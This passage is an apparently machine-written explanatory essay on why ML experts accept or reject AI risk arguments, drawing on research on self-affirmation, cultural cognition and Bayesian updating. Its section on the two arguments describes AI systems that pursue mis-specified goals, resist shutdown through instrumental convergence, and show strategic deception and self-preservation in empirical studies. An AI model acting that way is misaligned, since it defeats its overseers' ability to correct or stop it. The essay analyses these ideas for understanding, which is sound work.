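# Identity threat and defensive reasoning when technical experts receive AI risk arguments

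## Identity threat, defensive reasoning and the arguments about AI risk

Identity threat is information implying that a person, or a group they belong to, is less competent or less moral than they believe. People sometimes respond with defensive reasoning, which means judging evidence partly by whether its conclusion protects their identity. Psychologists have studied these reactions among smokers, students, patients and voters. ML practitioners, the people who research or build machine-learning systems in universities and industry, may react in some of the same ways to AI risk arguments. These are arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a comparable catastrophe.

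Equally able ML practitioners disagree about these arguments. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio now warns of "huge dangers" in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of his own company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about extinction and thinks Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is "deluded".

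In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and gave his reasons, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduce knowledge that people had already gathered. He expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, which he thinks rules out the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. An opponent can dispute each of these points on its merits, but a reader cannot tell from them whether LeCun reached his view by weighing the arguments or by protecting something he values. Nor can a reader tell from Bengio's alarm how Bengio reached his.

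Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts LeCun's estimate of effectively zero for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent. Field's own survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Field also observes that the online debate has started to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Such labels make a technical opinion a sign of whose side someone is on, which makes an identity-based explanation of the disagreement plausible. But the least worried people in the survey were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, so their views may simply reflect unfamiliarity. Other possible explanations are reasoned doubt, distrust of the people making the argument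 and career incentives.

### The two arguments

Two AI risk arguments are often used to persuade researchers. One holds that a highly capable system may not pursue exactly what its designers intended. Engineers train a machine-learning system on something they can measure, such as a score or a human rating, as a proxy for what they want. The two usually agree closely enough, but where they differ, training reinforces whatever raises the score. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the score measures the right thing. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. That failure was harmless, but the worry is that systems with far more skill and far more access to the world could find ways to get a high score that no designer had thought to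 exclude.

The other argument is that such a system may have reasons to resist being shut down. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, holds resources and prevents others from interfering. An agent that plans well enough would therefore tend to do these things whatever its final goal, even if it had no fear of death. Specialists call this instrumental convergence.

The arguments about mistaken goals and resistance to shutdown are more alarming together than either is alone. A mistaken goal is an ordinary engineering fault if someone can correct it, and resistance to shutdown would matter little in a system whose goals were right. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves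 unpredictably. Sceptics dispute different steps in this reasoning. They may hold that engineers will choose better objectives, that testing will catch the faults, that people can always turn the machine off, or that systems with the necessary abilities will never exist.

Psychology can help explain why people accept or reject the arguments about AI risk, but it cannot settle whether the arguments are correct. The state of the evidence matters here only because it determines how surprising a rejection is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties that loss of control would require, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limits. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. They add that their review does not refute the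 theoretical arguments, since the dynamics those arguments describe may appear only in more capable systems than those tested. Given this evidence, a competent reader can doubt the conclusion without protecting an identity. Even someone who rejects an argument because it threatens their identity may be right to reject it.

### What the arguments could threaten

Self-integrity, an idea from the psychologist Claude Steele, is a person's overall sense of being competent and good. *The Psychology of Self-Defense* (Sherman and Cohen, 2006) quotes his list of what people want to see in themselves, which also includes being "capable of controlling important outcomes". This last item is relevant to AI risk because an engineer who accepts that capable systems may not pursue what their designers intended has also accepted that skilled designers, perhaps including the engineer, do not fully control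 what they make.

Arguments about AI risk threaten an expert's sense of being a good person as well as their sense of competence. If advanced AI could kill a great many people, somebody who has spent fifteen years making AI more capable may have contributed to that danger. It is hard to believe both that one's work is harmful and that one is a decent person doing useful research, especially for someone who chose the field to cure diseases or understand the mind.

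AI risk arguments can also threaten practitioners as members of a profession. Even someone whose own project is harmless may think "outsiders are attacking my field". Sherman and Cohen distinguish threats to the individual self from threats to the collective self, the part of a person's identity that comes from belonging to a team, a nation or another group. A researcher who works on crop disease may feel no guilt about extinction but still bristle when a philosopher describes machine learning as a reckless discipline. If the researcher agreed with the philosopher, colleagues might also see it as disloyalty or gullibility.

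A practitioner whose salary, shares, grant or promotion depends on AI development continuing has a reason to resist the arguments that is separate from identity. This incentive acts most directly on what people say and do, so one would expect some practitioners to find the arguments persuasive in private but keep quiet at work, and to speak more freely in an anonymous survey or after leaving the company. An identity threat should produce sincere disbelief, in private as well as in public, even in a retired professor with no money or career at stake. The remedies also differ. Reminding people of what they value in their families or friendships might relieve a threat to their self-integrity, but it would not change their financial incentives.

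The main support for treating identity and livelihood as separate influences is Sherman and Cohen's observation that people may cling to beliefs tied to an important identity even against their "material self-interest". In practice the two overlap. The legal scholar Dan Kahan points out in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that groups give their members material benefits as well as status, and a profession is an obvious example. Money can also affect what people sincerely believe, so a researcher who would lose a job by agreeing that AI is dangerous may come to disagree honestly. Private disbelief among well-paid engineers therefore does not by itself establish that identity is influencing them.

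Identity can also push people towards accepting arguments about AI risk. Someone who has built a career, a circle of friends and a moral purpose around preventing an AI catastrophe would find it threatening to hear that the danger is small, and the same definitions apply to that person.

### How motives enter reasoning

Psychologists have disputed the old idea that people believe what suits them. In the 1970s, critics argued that every experiment said to show motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation: people reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more likely to them, given what they already believed. Ziva Kunda replied by proposing a mechanism in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People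 with accuracy goals tend to work harder and use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people with directional goals search their memories for facts and rules that would support the answer they want.

On Kunda's account, this search has limits. People cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and a strong opposing argument will often force them to give way. They also fail to notice that the search is lopsided, which Kunda describes with a borrowed phrase, the "illusion of objectivity". A researcher who would rather not think AI dangerous might recall decades of failed predictions about machine intelligence, while one with a stake in AI being dangerous might recall how often systems have done what sceptics had ruled out. Both sets of memories are accurate, and both researchers would feel that they had looked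 at the record.

Technical training offers no obvious protection against motivated reasoning, since a person who knows more has more material to build a justification with. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to it when they evaluate evidence. He also warns that a person who sees motivated reasoning only in opponents may be displaying it.

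### Self-affirmation theory

Steele's theory grew out of research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash. In early experiments, which Sherman (2013) reviews in *Self-Affirmation*, people who had the chance to affirm an important value were less likely to rationalise their decisions afterwards. This was hard to explain by inconsistency alone, because affirming a value did not remove the inconsistency. Steele proposed that people mainly want to preserve their overall self-integrity and can do so in several ways, an explanation he set out in full in the 1988 chapter *The Psychology of Self-Affirmation*.

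A person faced with a threat can accept the information and change, or respond to the threat directly by denying it, avoiding it or finding fault with the source. Some direct responses are more constructive, such as treating a failure as a lesson. A person can also draw on another part of life that gives them a sense of worth. Sherman and Cohen give the example of smokers, who can still think well of themselves despite knowing that smoking is harmful, because their sense of worth has other supports. A self-affirmation exercise deliberately provides such a support. Typically, the participant picks a personally important value, such as friendship or a sense of humour, and writes about it for a few minutes before reading the threatening message.

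The self-affirmation essay can also test why people resist a message. It contains no information about smoking, capital punishment or AI. If people who write it become more open to an unwelcome message than people who don't, Sherman and Cohen argue, their usual resistance must have come at least partly from a need to protect self-integrity. The argument is not conclusive. Sherman concedes that many psychologists consider the question of how affirmation works unresolved. He proposes that it strengthens people's sense of their resources, widens their perspective and loosens the connection between the self and the threat. A wider perspective could make a reader more receptive for reasons that have little to do with protecting self-integrity, which makes the results of self-affirmation experiments harder to interpret.

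### Cultural cognition

The other tradition began with public disputes about pollution and nuclear power. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice and fear the dangers that fit their preferred way of organising society. Those who value free enterprise tend to play down environmental risks, because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce. Those who value equality and solidarity already distrust industry, so they readily believe in the same risks. People who favour a clear social hierarchy, on this theory, also resist environmental warnings, because they hear them as attacks on the competence of the people in charge.

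Cultural cognition is Kahan and his colleagues' version of the theory, built so that researchers could test it. They place each respondent on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community, and compare those positions with the respondent's beliefs about particular risks. Douglas and Wildavsky had reasoned that people hold certain beliefs because the beliefs sustain their way of life, which left it unclear how a society's needs could shape an individual's beliefs. Kahan and his colleagues changed the explanation to one based on individual psychology. Kahan's main mechanism is identity-protective cognition, in which people credit or dismiss evidence to keep their standing in a group that matters to them. Believing the wrong thing can estrange a person from friends, interfere with the group's practices or make the whole group look foolish, and people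 avoid these outcomes without realising it.

Kahan's team devised the scales for the general public in the United States, and he suspects they would work poorly if simply translated for use elsewhere. They measure broad political values, not loyalty to a profession. An ML laboratory or research community could well be the kind of group Kahan has in mind, with its own heroes and its own idea of what a serious person believes, but extending the theory to such groups requires separate evidence.

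The two theories also lead to different advice. If researchers are defensive because the argument threatens their self-integrity, a private exercise about an unrelated value should help, whoever makes the argument. If they are protecting their standing in a group, they may need to hear the argument from a respected colleague, or see that they can accept it without joining the opposing group.

### Reading the size of an effect

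Psychologists often report the results of such experiments as an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out individual scores are. Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a class that gets extra coaching averages 62 while a class that gets none averages 60. Then d is 2/10, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If marks follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen coached student would beat a randomly chosen uncoached one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if coaching made no difference. If the coached class averaged 68 instead, d would be 0.8, which is usually called large, and the coached student would score higher about 71 percent of the time, though the uncoached student would still do better in more than a quarter of pairings.

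## Telling defensive rejection from reasoned rejection

Rejecting an AI risk argument is not in itself evidence of defensiveness. A reader can understand the argument, think it fairly good, give it the weight it deserves and still consider its conclusion very unlikely. Before calling that reader defensive, an observer has to know how much the argument should have changed the reader's beliefs, which depends on what the reader believed beforehand and how much they trust the person making the argument.

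### How far an argument should move a reader

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct size of a change of mind. In its simplest form it deals in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are those the reader should give it afterwards. A probability of 20 percent equals odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

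Suppose a well-informed researcher makes a good argument that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and that the probability of the researcher making an argument this good is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, since clever people also make good arguments for false claims. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.3, or 3. A reader who starts at 1 percent goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. A reader who starts at 20 percent goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

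Neither reader is biased. They gave the argument the same weight, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 40, and the first reader will probably still tell colleagues that the idea is far-fetched. That reader would need five independent arguments of the same strength to think a catastrophe more likely than not, while the second would need only two. Independent arguments are also hard to find. The arguments about mistaken goals and resistance to shutdown are largely parts of one case, so together they count for less than two independent arguments.

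Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, makes the same point with an imaginary experiment on climate change. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study, and all six agree that it favours human-caused warming by a ratio of 3. The two parties still end up further apart than they began. One reason is that they started with different opinions. The other is that two of the Republicans had already read the study and adjusted their opinions to it, so they rightly gave it no extra weight the second time. Similarly, an ML practitioner who raised their estimate of the risk from 1 to 3 percent when they first heard an AI risk argument ten years ago should stay at 3 percent when they hear it again at a conference, even if this looks stubborn to the speaker.

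### Doubting the speaker

Now suppose the reader suspects that the speaker would make the argument whether or not the claim is true, perhaps because it attracts funding or because everyone in the speaker's circle makes it. The reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance of this, and in that case expects to hear the argument with probability 0.9 either way. The overall probability of hearing the argument is still 0.9 if the claim is true, but if the claim is false it rises from 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 0.9/0.78, about 1.15, so a reader who initially gave the claim a 20 percent chance ends at 22 percent instead of 43.

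The economist Dean Baker applied this sort of discount to warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about their own products. In *The Big Whine*, Baker (2026) told readers to ask first how the people giving the warnings profit from them. He compared the three men to a fertiliser company that announces that its product causes cancer and keeps making it. Baker's suspicion is a reason to give the executives' word little weight, but it does not apply to a professor with nothing to sell. It also matters little when readers can check each step of an argument themselves, because they then don't need to know why the speaker made it.

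Strong distrust can even push a reader away from the speaker's claim. If a reader thinks the speaker is more likely to warn of a danger when it isn't real than when it is, the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the warning should make the reader less worried. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how several beliefs depend on one another, to people's reactions to the scientific consensus on climate change. A small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists moved away from the consensus when they were told about it, and the model reproduced this reaction without breaking Bayes' rule.

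The distrust may still be unreasonable. The calculation takes the reader's 80 percent as given, so using Bayes' rule doesn't show whether the speaker deserves it. But Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that when people see someone reject a source they find credible, they often make the mistake of concluding that the other person must want something other than the truth, when the two may simply disagree about whom to trust. Someone who admires Bengio could easily make this mistake about a colleague who doesn't.

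### What a defensive reader does differently

A defensive reader sets the likelihood ratio by something other than the quality of the evidence. In politically motivated reasoning, as Kahan defines it, people set the ratio by how crediting the evidence would affect their standing in their group. The definition extends easily to threats to self-integrity, since Kahan counts keeping a good opinion of oneself among the goals that can distort reasoning. In the running example, a defensive reader would give the argument that AI is dangerous a ratio of 1, as though it contained no information, but would give an equally good argument that AI is safe a ratio of 3.

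The effect of defensive reasoning builds up over repeated arguments. Suppose two readers start at 20 percent and hear one good argument on each side, each of which should change the odds by a factor of 3. The fair reader goes up to 43 percent and comes back down to 20. The defensive reader ignores the unwelcome argument, accepts the welcome one and falls to about 8 percent. After three such pairs of arguments, the defensive reader is below 1 percent, while the fair reader is still at 20. By then, nobody could tell the defensive reader apart from an honest sceptic who started at 1 percent just by asking what each believes today.

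Confirmation bias makes the diagnosis even harder, because it leads people to judge evidence by whether it agrees with what they already think, regardless of their identity. Kahan argues that identity-protective reasoning looks the same, because identity shapes both people's earlier beliefs and their reaction to new evidence. He proposes to separate the two by changing what the evidence means for people's identities while keeping the evidence the same. For example, an experimenter could give every practitioner the same safety test result, but tell half that it supports regulation by outsiders and half that it calls for better engineering. Practitioners with confirmation bias would react the same way to both versions. If practitioners found the result more convincing when it called for engineering, Kahan would take this as a sign that identity was influencing their judgment.

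### Why common experiments cannot separate motive from prior belief

Psychologists usually look for motivated reasoning with one of two designs, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that both are often flawed. In "Outcome Switching", all participants read about a study with the same methods, but some are given a result they welcome and others a result they don't. In "Party Cues", they read identical information endorsed either by their own side or by the other side. Random assignment lets researchers say what caused a difference only if the assignment changes nothing else that could affect the outcome. But switching a study's result also changes how well it fits what participants already believed, and switching the endorser also changes how much they trust the information.

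The running example shows how badly this can mislead. A reader who starts at 1 percent hears one speaker argue that AI will cause a catastrophe and another argue that it won't. For each speaker, the reader sees an 80 percent chance that the speaker would make the argument whether or not it is true, and a 20 percent chance that the speaker is discriminating, meaning three times as likely to make the argument if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the reassuring speaker is discriminating should stay at about 20 percent, while the chance for the alarming speaker should fall to about 8 percent. A discriminating speaker would seldom argue for something the reader considers almost certainly false, so hearing the alarming argument makes it less likely that the speaker is discriminating. In an experiment, this reader's ratings of the two speakers would look like identity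 protection, although the reader has no stake in the matter and gave both arguments the same weight of about 1.15.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) argue in *Reasoning about climate change* that when new information contradicts a lot of what someone knows, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable. They therefore hold that if an effect of identity disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, it is not positive evidence of political motivation.

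*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves that, under one natural model of motivated belief, measuring whether a person's beliefs changed too little after the evidence cannot show whether they rejected it defensively. In that model, for anyone whose wishes influence their beliefs, there is a possible unbiased reasoner with different starting assumptions who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. So even if a practitioner's rejection of AI risk fits Bayes' rule, identity may still have played a part.

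### Better tests of motive

Some experiments avoid the problem by ensuring that prior beliefs cannot explain the result. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked participants for a number that they thought the true answer to a political question was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that the answer was higher or lower than their number, and they judged whether the source was truthful. By a participant's own estimate, a truthful source and a false one were equally likely to say "higher", so the message was no evidence about the source (a likelihood ratio of 1) and participants should have trusted both messages equally. They were more trusting when the message suited their politics, on subjects that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

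Another approach is to give people a new identity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Tyler Hubeny and two colleagues gave over 600 Americans a phony personality test and then randomly put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements were true, including one about the two countries' Nobel Prizes. They accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other. Because the teams were random, their members' knowledge of the two countries should not have differed. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that apparent bias always comes from differences in knowledge. It does not show how much of a real dispute comes from identity, because people in real disputes also differ in knowledge.

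Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested whether identity distorts how people read evidence by varying the order in which they received information. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same conclusion whichever of two facts they learn first. If identity distorts their reading, learning which party supports a policy should affect them more when it comes before the reasons for and against than when it comes after. In the first study, which used real American ballot propositions, party endorsements had no greater effect when they came first. Participants did follow their own party's endorsements, and they rated reasons that agreed with those endorsements as more persuasive. But Little and Nunnari point out that people who sincerely believe their party tends to back good policies would do the same.

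In the second study, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and randomly told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were still about 7 percent more likely to back the proposition if they were arguing for it than if they were arguing against it. When participants knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent, because having a case to make had changed how they read the evidence. Little and Nunnari also suggest, more speculatively, that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, the people who debate AI risk in public, on either side, may be less typical of their colleagues than they seem.

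These experiments show that motives can distort how people weigh evidence, and that researchers can easily see such distortion where there is none. The experiments tested people on political questions and general knowledge, so they don't show how often ML practitioners reason defensively about AI.

### What each explanation predicts

A single rejection is consistent with many explanations, so what changes a reader's mind is more useful evidence. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only one that applied.

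| Explanation | Affirming an unrelated value first | Hearing it from a trusted colleague | Having more technical skill | Receiving more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity threat | Readers become more open | Helps if they fear for their standing in the group | May supply better excuses for rejecting the argument | Helps little while the threat remains |
| Prior belief | No change | Helps only as far as the colleague's opinion is new evidence | Brings judgements closer to prior beliefs | Moves readers gradually, though sceptics stay lower |
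| Distrust of the source | No change | Helps a good deal | Lets readers check the argument without trusting the speaker | Helps if it comes from elsewhere or readers can check it |
| Unfamiliarity | No change | Helps only if the colleague explains it better | Helps little without knowledge of AI safety | Has a large effect |
| Incentives | No change | Makes agreement safer if the colleague has power over careers | No clear effect | May change private opinions more than public ones |

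Self-affirmation should reduce rejection much only if identity threat is causing it. Writing about friendship should not teach readers about an unfamiliar subject, make a distrusted speaker more honest, or remove a reader's financial interest in rejecting the argument. The test still needs to compare good and bad arguments, because if affirmed readers also became more willing to accept a worthless argument, the essay would have made them more agreeable without making them fairer.

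Having a trusted colleague make the argument is a less informative test. If practitioners accept an argument from a fellow engineer after rejecting it from a philosopher, they may have felt less threatened, or they may have thought the engineer was more likely to know. Druckman and McGrath stress that these two cases need different remedies. People who want the truth but distrust the source need evidence they find credible, while people protecting an identity may need a version of the message that doesn't threaten it.

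Skill seems to separate identity threat from the other explanations more cleanly, because defensive readers should use extra ability to defend themselves. Bago and colleagues tested this by limiting how much people could think. Some participants judged arguments about climate change in 28 seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and others took as long as they liked. Those with time to think judged the arguments more in line with their existing beliefs about the climate. Thinking did not increase the effect of party loyalty once the analysis accounted for those beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, likewise found that more analytic people came closer to an unbiased benchmark when updating their political beliefs. Neither result rules out the possibility that identity had already shaped people's prior beliefs. Kahan's research instead supports motivated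 numeracy, the claim that people good with numbers use that skill selectively, though *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that his explanation involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning.

Added information should work best on readers who have never properly met the argument. Someone who has only seen a headline saying that AI might kill everyone has almost nothing to update on, but might well give the full argument a likelihood ratio of 3. In Field's survey, the least worried experts were less familiar with safety concepts, which makes it a serious possibility that some of them have never properly met the argument. A reader who doesn't change their mind after a full explanation could still have a low prior, an unanswered objection or a threatened identity. If ML practitioners are at all like the voters in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less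 so in hostile contexts*, the explanation should also persuade them less in a hostile setting.

Several of these explanations probably apply to real readers at once. An engineer may have good reasons for initially putting the risk at 1 percent, distrust the person speaking, and also dislike what the argument implies about engineers.

### Does a motive make a belief wrong?

Even if an observer establishes that a practitioner rejects AI risk partly for defensive reasons, it doesn't follow that AI is dangerous, because people can believe true things for bad reasons.

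The motive can affect how much weight an expert's testimony deserves. Most people cannot judge the technical arguments and rely partly on what experts tell them, so it matters whether an expert's opinion responds to the evidence. By the earlier calculation, if a listener is 80 percent sure that a practitioner would call AI safe regardless of the facts, hearing the practitioner say so favors safety by a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 instead of 3. This is very weak evidence for safety, not evidence of danger, so the listener should return roughly to the view they held before the practitioner spoke.

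In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2015) asks when one person may reasonably discount another's opinion as biased. He rejects an argument he calls "Dogmatic Dismissal": I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and because my opponent is clever and well informed, only bias can explain the mistake. Anyone could use this argument against any opponent, including a better-informed one, and never change their mind. Someone convinced of AI risk uses it when they say that LeCun is too intelligent to be honestly mistaken.

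Ballantyne thinks a better approach starts from something known to bias people in general, then considers what might counteract it. He borrows the case of a man at a school music contest who says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and who turns out to be Aksel's father. A listener can discount the father's opinion without first assuming that Kirsten played better. But if the father is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, the listener has less reason to discount it.

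Working in AI is a plausible source of bias, as fatherhood is. But an ML practitioner also has some of the judge's advantages, such as detailed knowledge of what the systems can do and a professional habit of testing ideas against results. Whether the bias or these advantages matter more is a factual question. Ballantyne concludes more generally that people less often have good grounds for discounting their opponents than they would like.

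### Motives on both sides

People who accept AI risk can reason defensively too, since they may have grants, reputations, friendships and a sense of purpose to protect. They could assign a likelihood ratio of 3 to every report of an AI system behaving badly but treat every reassuring result as uninformative, with a ratio of 1, which is the same error in the opposite direction. Many also have a motive to doubt the risk, because they love technology and would be delighted to learn that AI was safe to build.

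Commentators have focused on financial motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, suggests that extinction warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to this and similar suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

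Alexander gives strong evidence against the theory that the warnings are a sales trick. Someone who only wanted to sell AI would be unlikely to give the same warnings years before having any to sell, or to risk a fortune by leaving. But while this evidence shows that these people are sincere, it doesn't rule out identity-protective reasoning, because people who reason that way are sincere too. Someone who gives up shares may gain admiration in a community they value more than the money.

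A career is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because people choose careers to suit their beliefs. Someone convinced that AI could end humanity is likely to look for work preventing that, and someone who finds the idea silly is likely to keep building AI. Their beliefs would match their financial interests even if money had no influence on what they believed.

One objection to this is that an observer can find a motive for any position. AI developers benefit from playing down the danger, because they would rather be inventors than a threat to others, but they also benefit from playing it up, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Both explanations would apply almost as well to nuclear power. An observer who looks for a motive will find one whether or not the person reasoned defensively, so finding one is little evidence of defensive reasoning (its likelihood ratio is close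 to 1).

The objection works against explanations made up afterwards to fit an opinion, but not against a prediction that could fail. If identity threat explains some of the rejection of AI risk, then reducing the threat should change how practitioners weigh a good argument, even though the argument stays the same. If nothing changes, the explanation loses support. Researchers can run the same test on people who accept AI risk by giving them a well-made study that finds some feared behaviour to be rare. Motives that are equally easy to allege may differ greatly in strength, and an experiment on both groups could measure the difference.

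## Self-affirmation experiments

Participants in a self-affirmation experiment usually start by ranking about ten values and personal qualities, such as creativity, a sense of humour or relations with friends, by personal importance. The experimenter then randomly assigns them to two groups. One group spends several minutes writing about why their top-ranked value matters to them and describing a time when it did. The control group writes about why a low-ranked value might matter to somebody else. Everybody then reads or watches a threatening message and says how convincing it is, how much danger they think they are in or what they plan to do about it. If the first group accepts more of the message, the writing exercise probably caused the difference, because the assignment was random.

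Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) remark in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* that students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into a self-affirmation, so in one experiment the researchers had control participants list everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. They also presented the experiment as a study of memory, because people resist more when they know that someone wants to persuade them.

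### Why the value should be unrelated to the threat

Sherman and Hartson (2011), in *Reconciling Self-Protection with Self-Improvement*, list roles, relationships, beliefs and group memberships among the sources of a person's self-worth. A self-affirmation essay should be about a source that the message does not threaten. A smoker reading about cancer could write about kindness, but writing about looking after their health might make the message more threatening. For a similar reason, Cohen and colleagues left religion and family values off the list of essay topics when they wanted to change opinions about capital punishment.

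General self-esteem does not have the same effect as self-affirmation. In earlier research that Cohen and colleagues discuss, people with high self-esteem were harder to persuade, presumably because they had more confidence in their own opinions. Affirmation seems to work by reminding people of a source of worth outside the dispute. The psychologist Clayton Critcher describes an experiment on people who had just failed a test. Among those who wrote no affirmation, feelings of self-worth depended heavily on how good they thought they were at such tests (a standardised coefficient of 0.59, where 0 would mean no relationship). Among those who wrote one, the coefficient was only 0.08, and their feelings followed their usual self-esteem instead. According to *Self-affirmations provide a broader perspective on self-threat* (2015), affirmed people considered the threatened part of themselves just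 as important but felt less defined by it.

### The founding experiments

Some of the best-known evidence comes from two experiments on health warnings conducted with students at Stanford University and reported in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (Sherman, Nelson and Steele, 2000). In one, 60 women, 28 of whom drank coffee, read an article linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which it described as a precursor of breast cancer. Half then filled in a questionnaire about their most important value, which served as the affirmation, and half about their least important. On a nine-point scale of acceptance of the article's conclusions, unaffirmed coffee drinkers averaged 4.15, unaffirmed women who didn't drink coffee averaged 6.22, and affirmed coffee drinkers averaged 7.23. Affirmed coffee drinkers also intended to cut down on caffeine far more than unaffirmed coffee drinkers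 did. Affirmation made no reliable difference to the women who didn't drink coffee, who had no reason to feel threatened by the article.

The other experiment measured behaviour. Sixty-one sexually active students wrote about a value for five minutes, then watched a 12-minute video in which young people with AIDS talked about their lives. Affirmed students rated their own risk of HIV at 4.02 out of 9, compared with 2.78 for the others, after adjustment for how worried they had been beforehand. The experimenter then left them alone with a jar of condoms at ten cents each. Half of the affirmed students (16) bought some, compared with a quarter of the others (7). If one fewer affirmed student had bought condoms, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual standard, under which chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent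 of the time.

Cohen and colleagues turned from health to politics. This is closer to a dispute among experts because participants were defending opinions rather than habits. They recruited 72 students with strong views on capital punishment and gave each a fictitious four-page scientific report attacking those views. Supporters read that murder rates rose in 12 of 14 states after the death penalty was adopted, while opponents read that they fell, and both versions described the same methods. Students who had first written about a quality they valued responded more favourably to the report than students who had listed their meals, on a combined measure that included their opinion of its authors. However, their overall attitude to capital punishment moved no further than the other group's.

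Cohen and colleagues suspected that the essay was too weak to affect such a central opinion, so they tried a stronger affirmation on another 80 students. The experimenter told affirmed participants that they had scored in the top 5 percent on a test of social perceptiveness, then interviewed them about how they had become so perceptive. This time the affirmed participants changed their attitudes more. About 62 percent of them moved at least two points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared with about 40 percent of participants who took the test without hearing their results. Reviews often cite this result as evidence for self-affirmation in politics, but it came from flattering feedback, not values writing.

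### Better judgement or mere agreeableness

All these results would look much the same if affirmation made people easier to persuade. If it instead made them fairer readers, they would give more weight to good unwelcome arguments but no more to bad ones.

The coffee experiment is less reassuring on this point than it first appears. Women who didn't drink coffee had no obvious reason to be defensive, so their ratings of about 6 roughly indicate how an unthreatened reader judged the article. If affirmation only removed defensiveness, affirmed coffee drinkers should have given similar ratings, but theirs were well above that. The article was also misleading. Sherman and colleagues told participants afterwards that real research on caffeine and breast cancer was inconclusive and contradictory. The women couldn't have known that, but those who resisted the article ended up closer to the truth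 than those who didn't.

Some of the same experiment's data do suggest better judgement, in that affirmed women's conclusions seem to have followed their reasons more closely. The women listed their thoughts about the article, and affirmed women's thoughts were no more favourable on average than unaffirmed women's. But affirmed women accepted the article more when their thoughts about it were favourable (a correlation of 0.46), while among unaffirmed women the two were almost unrelated (0.09).

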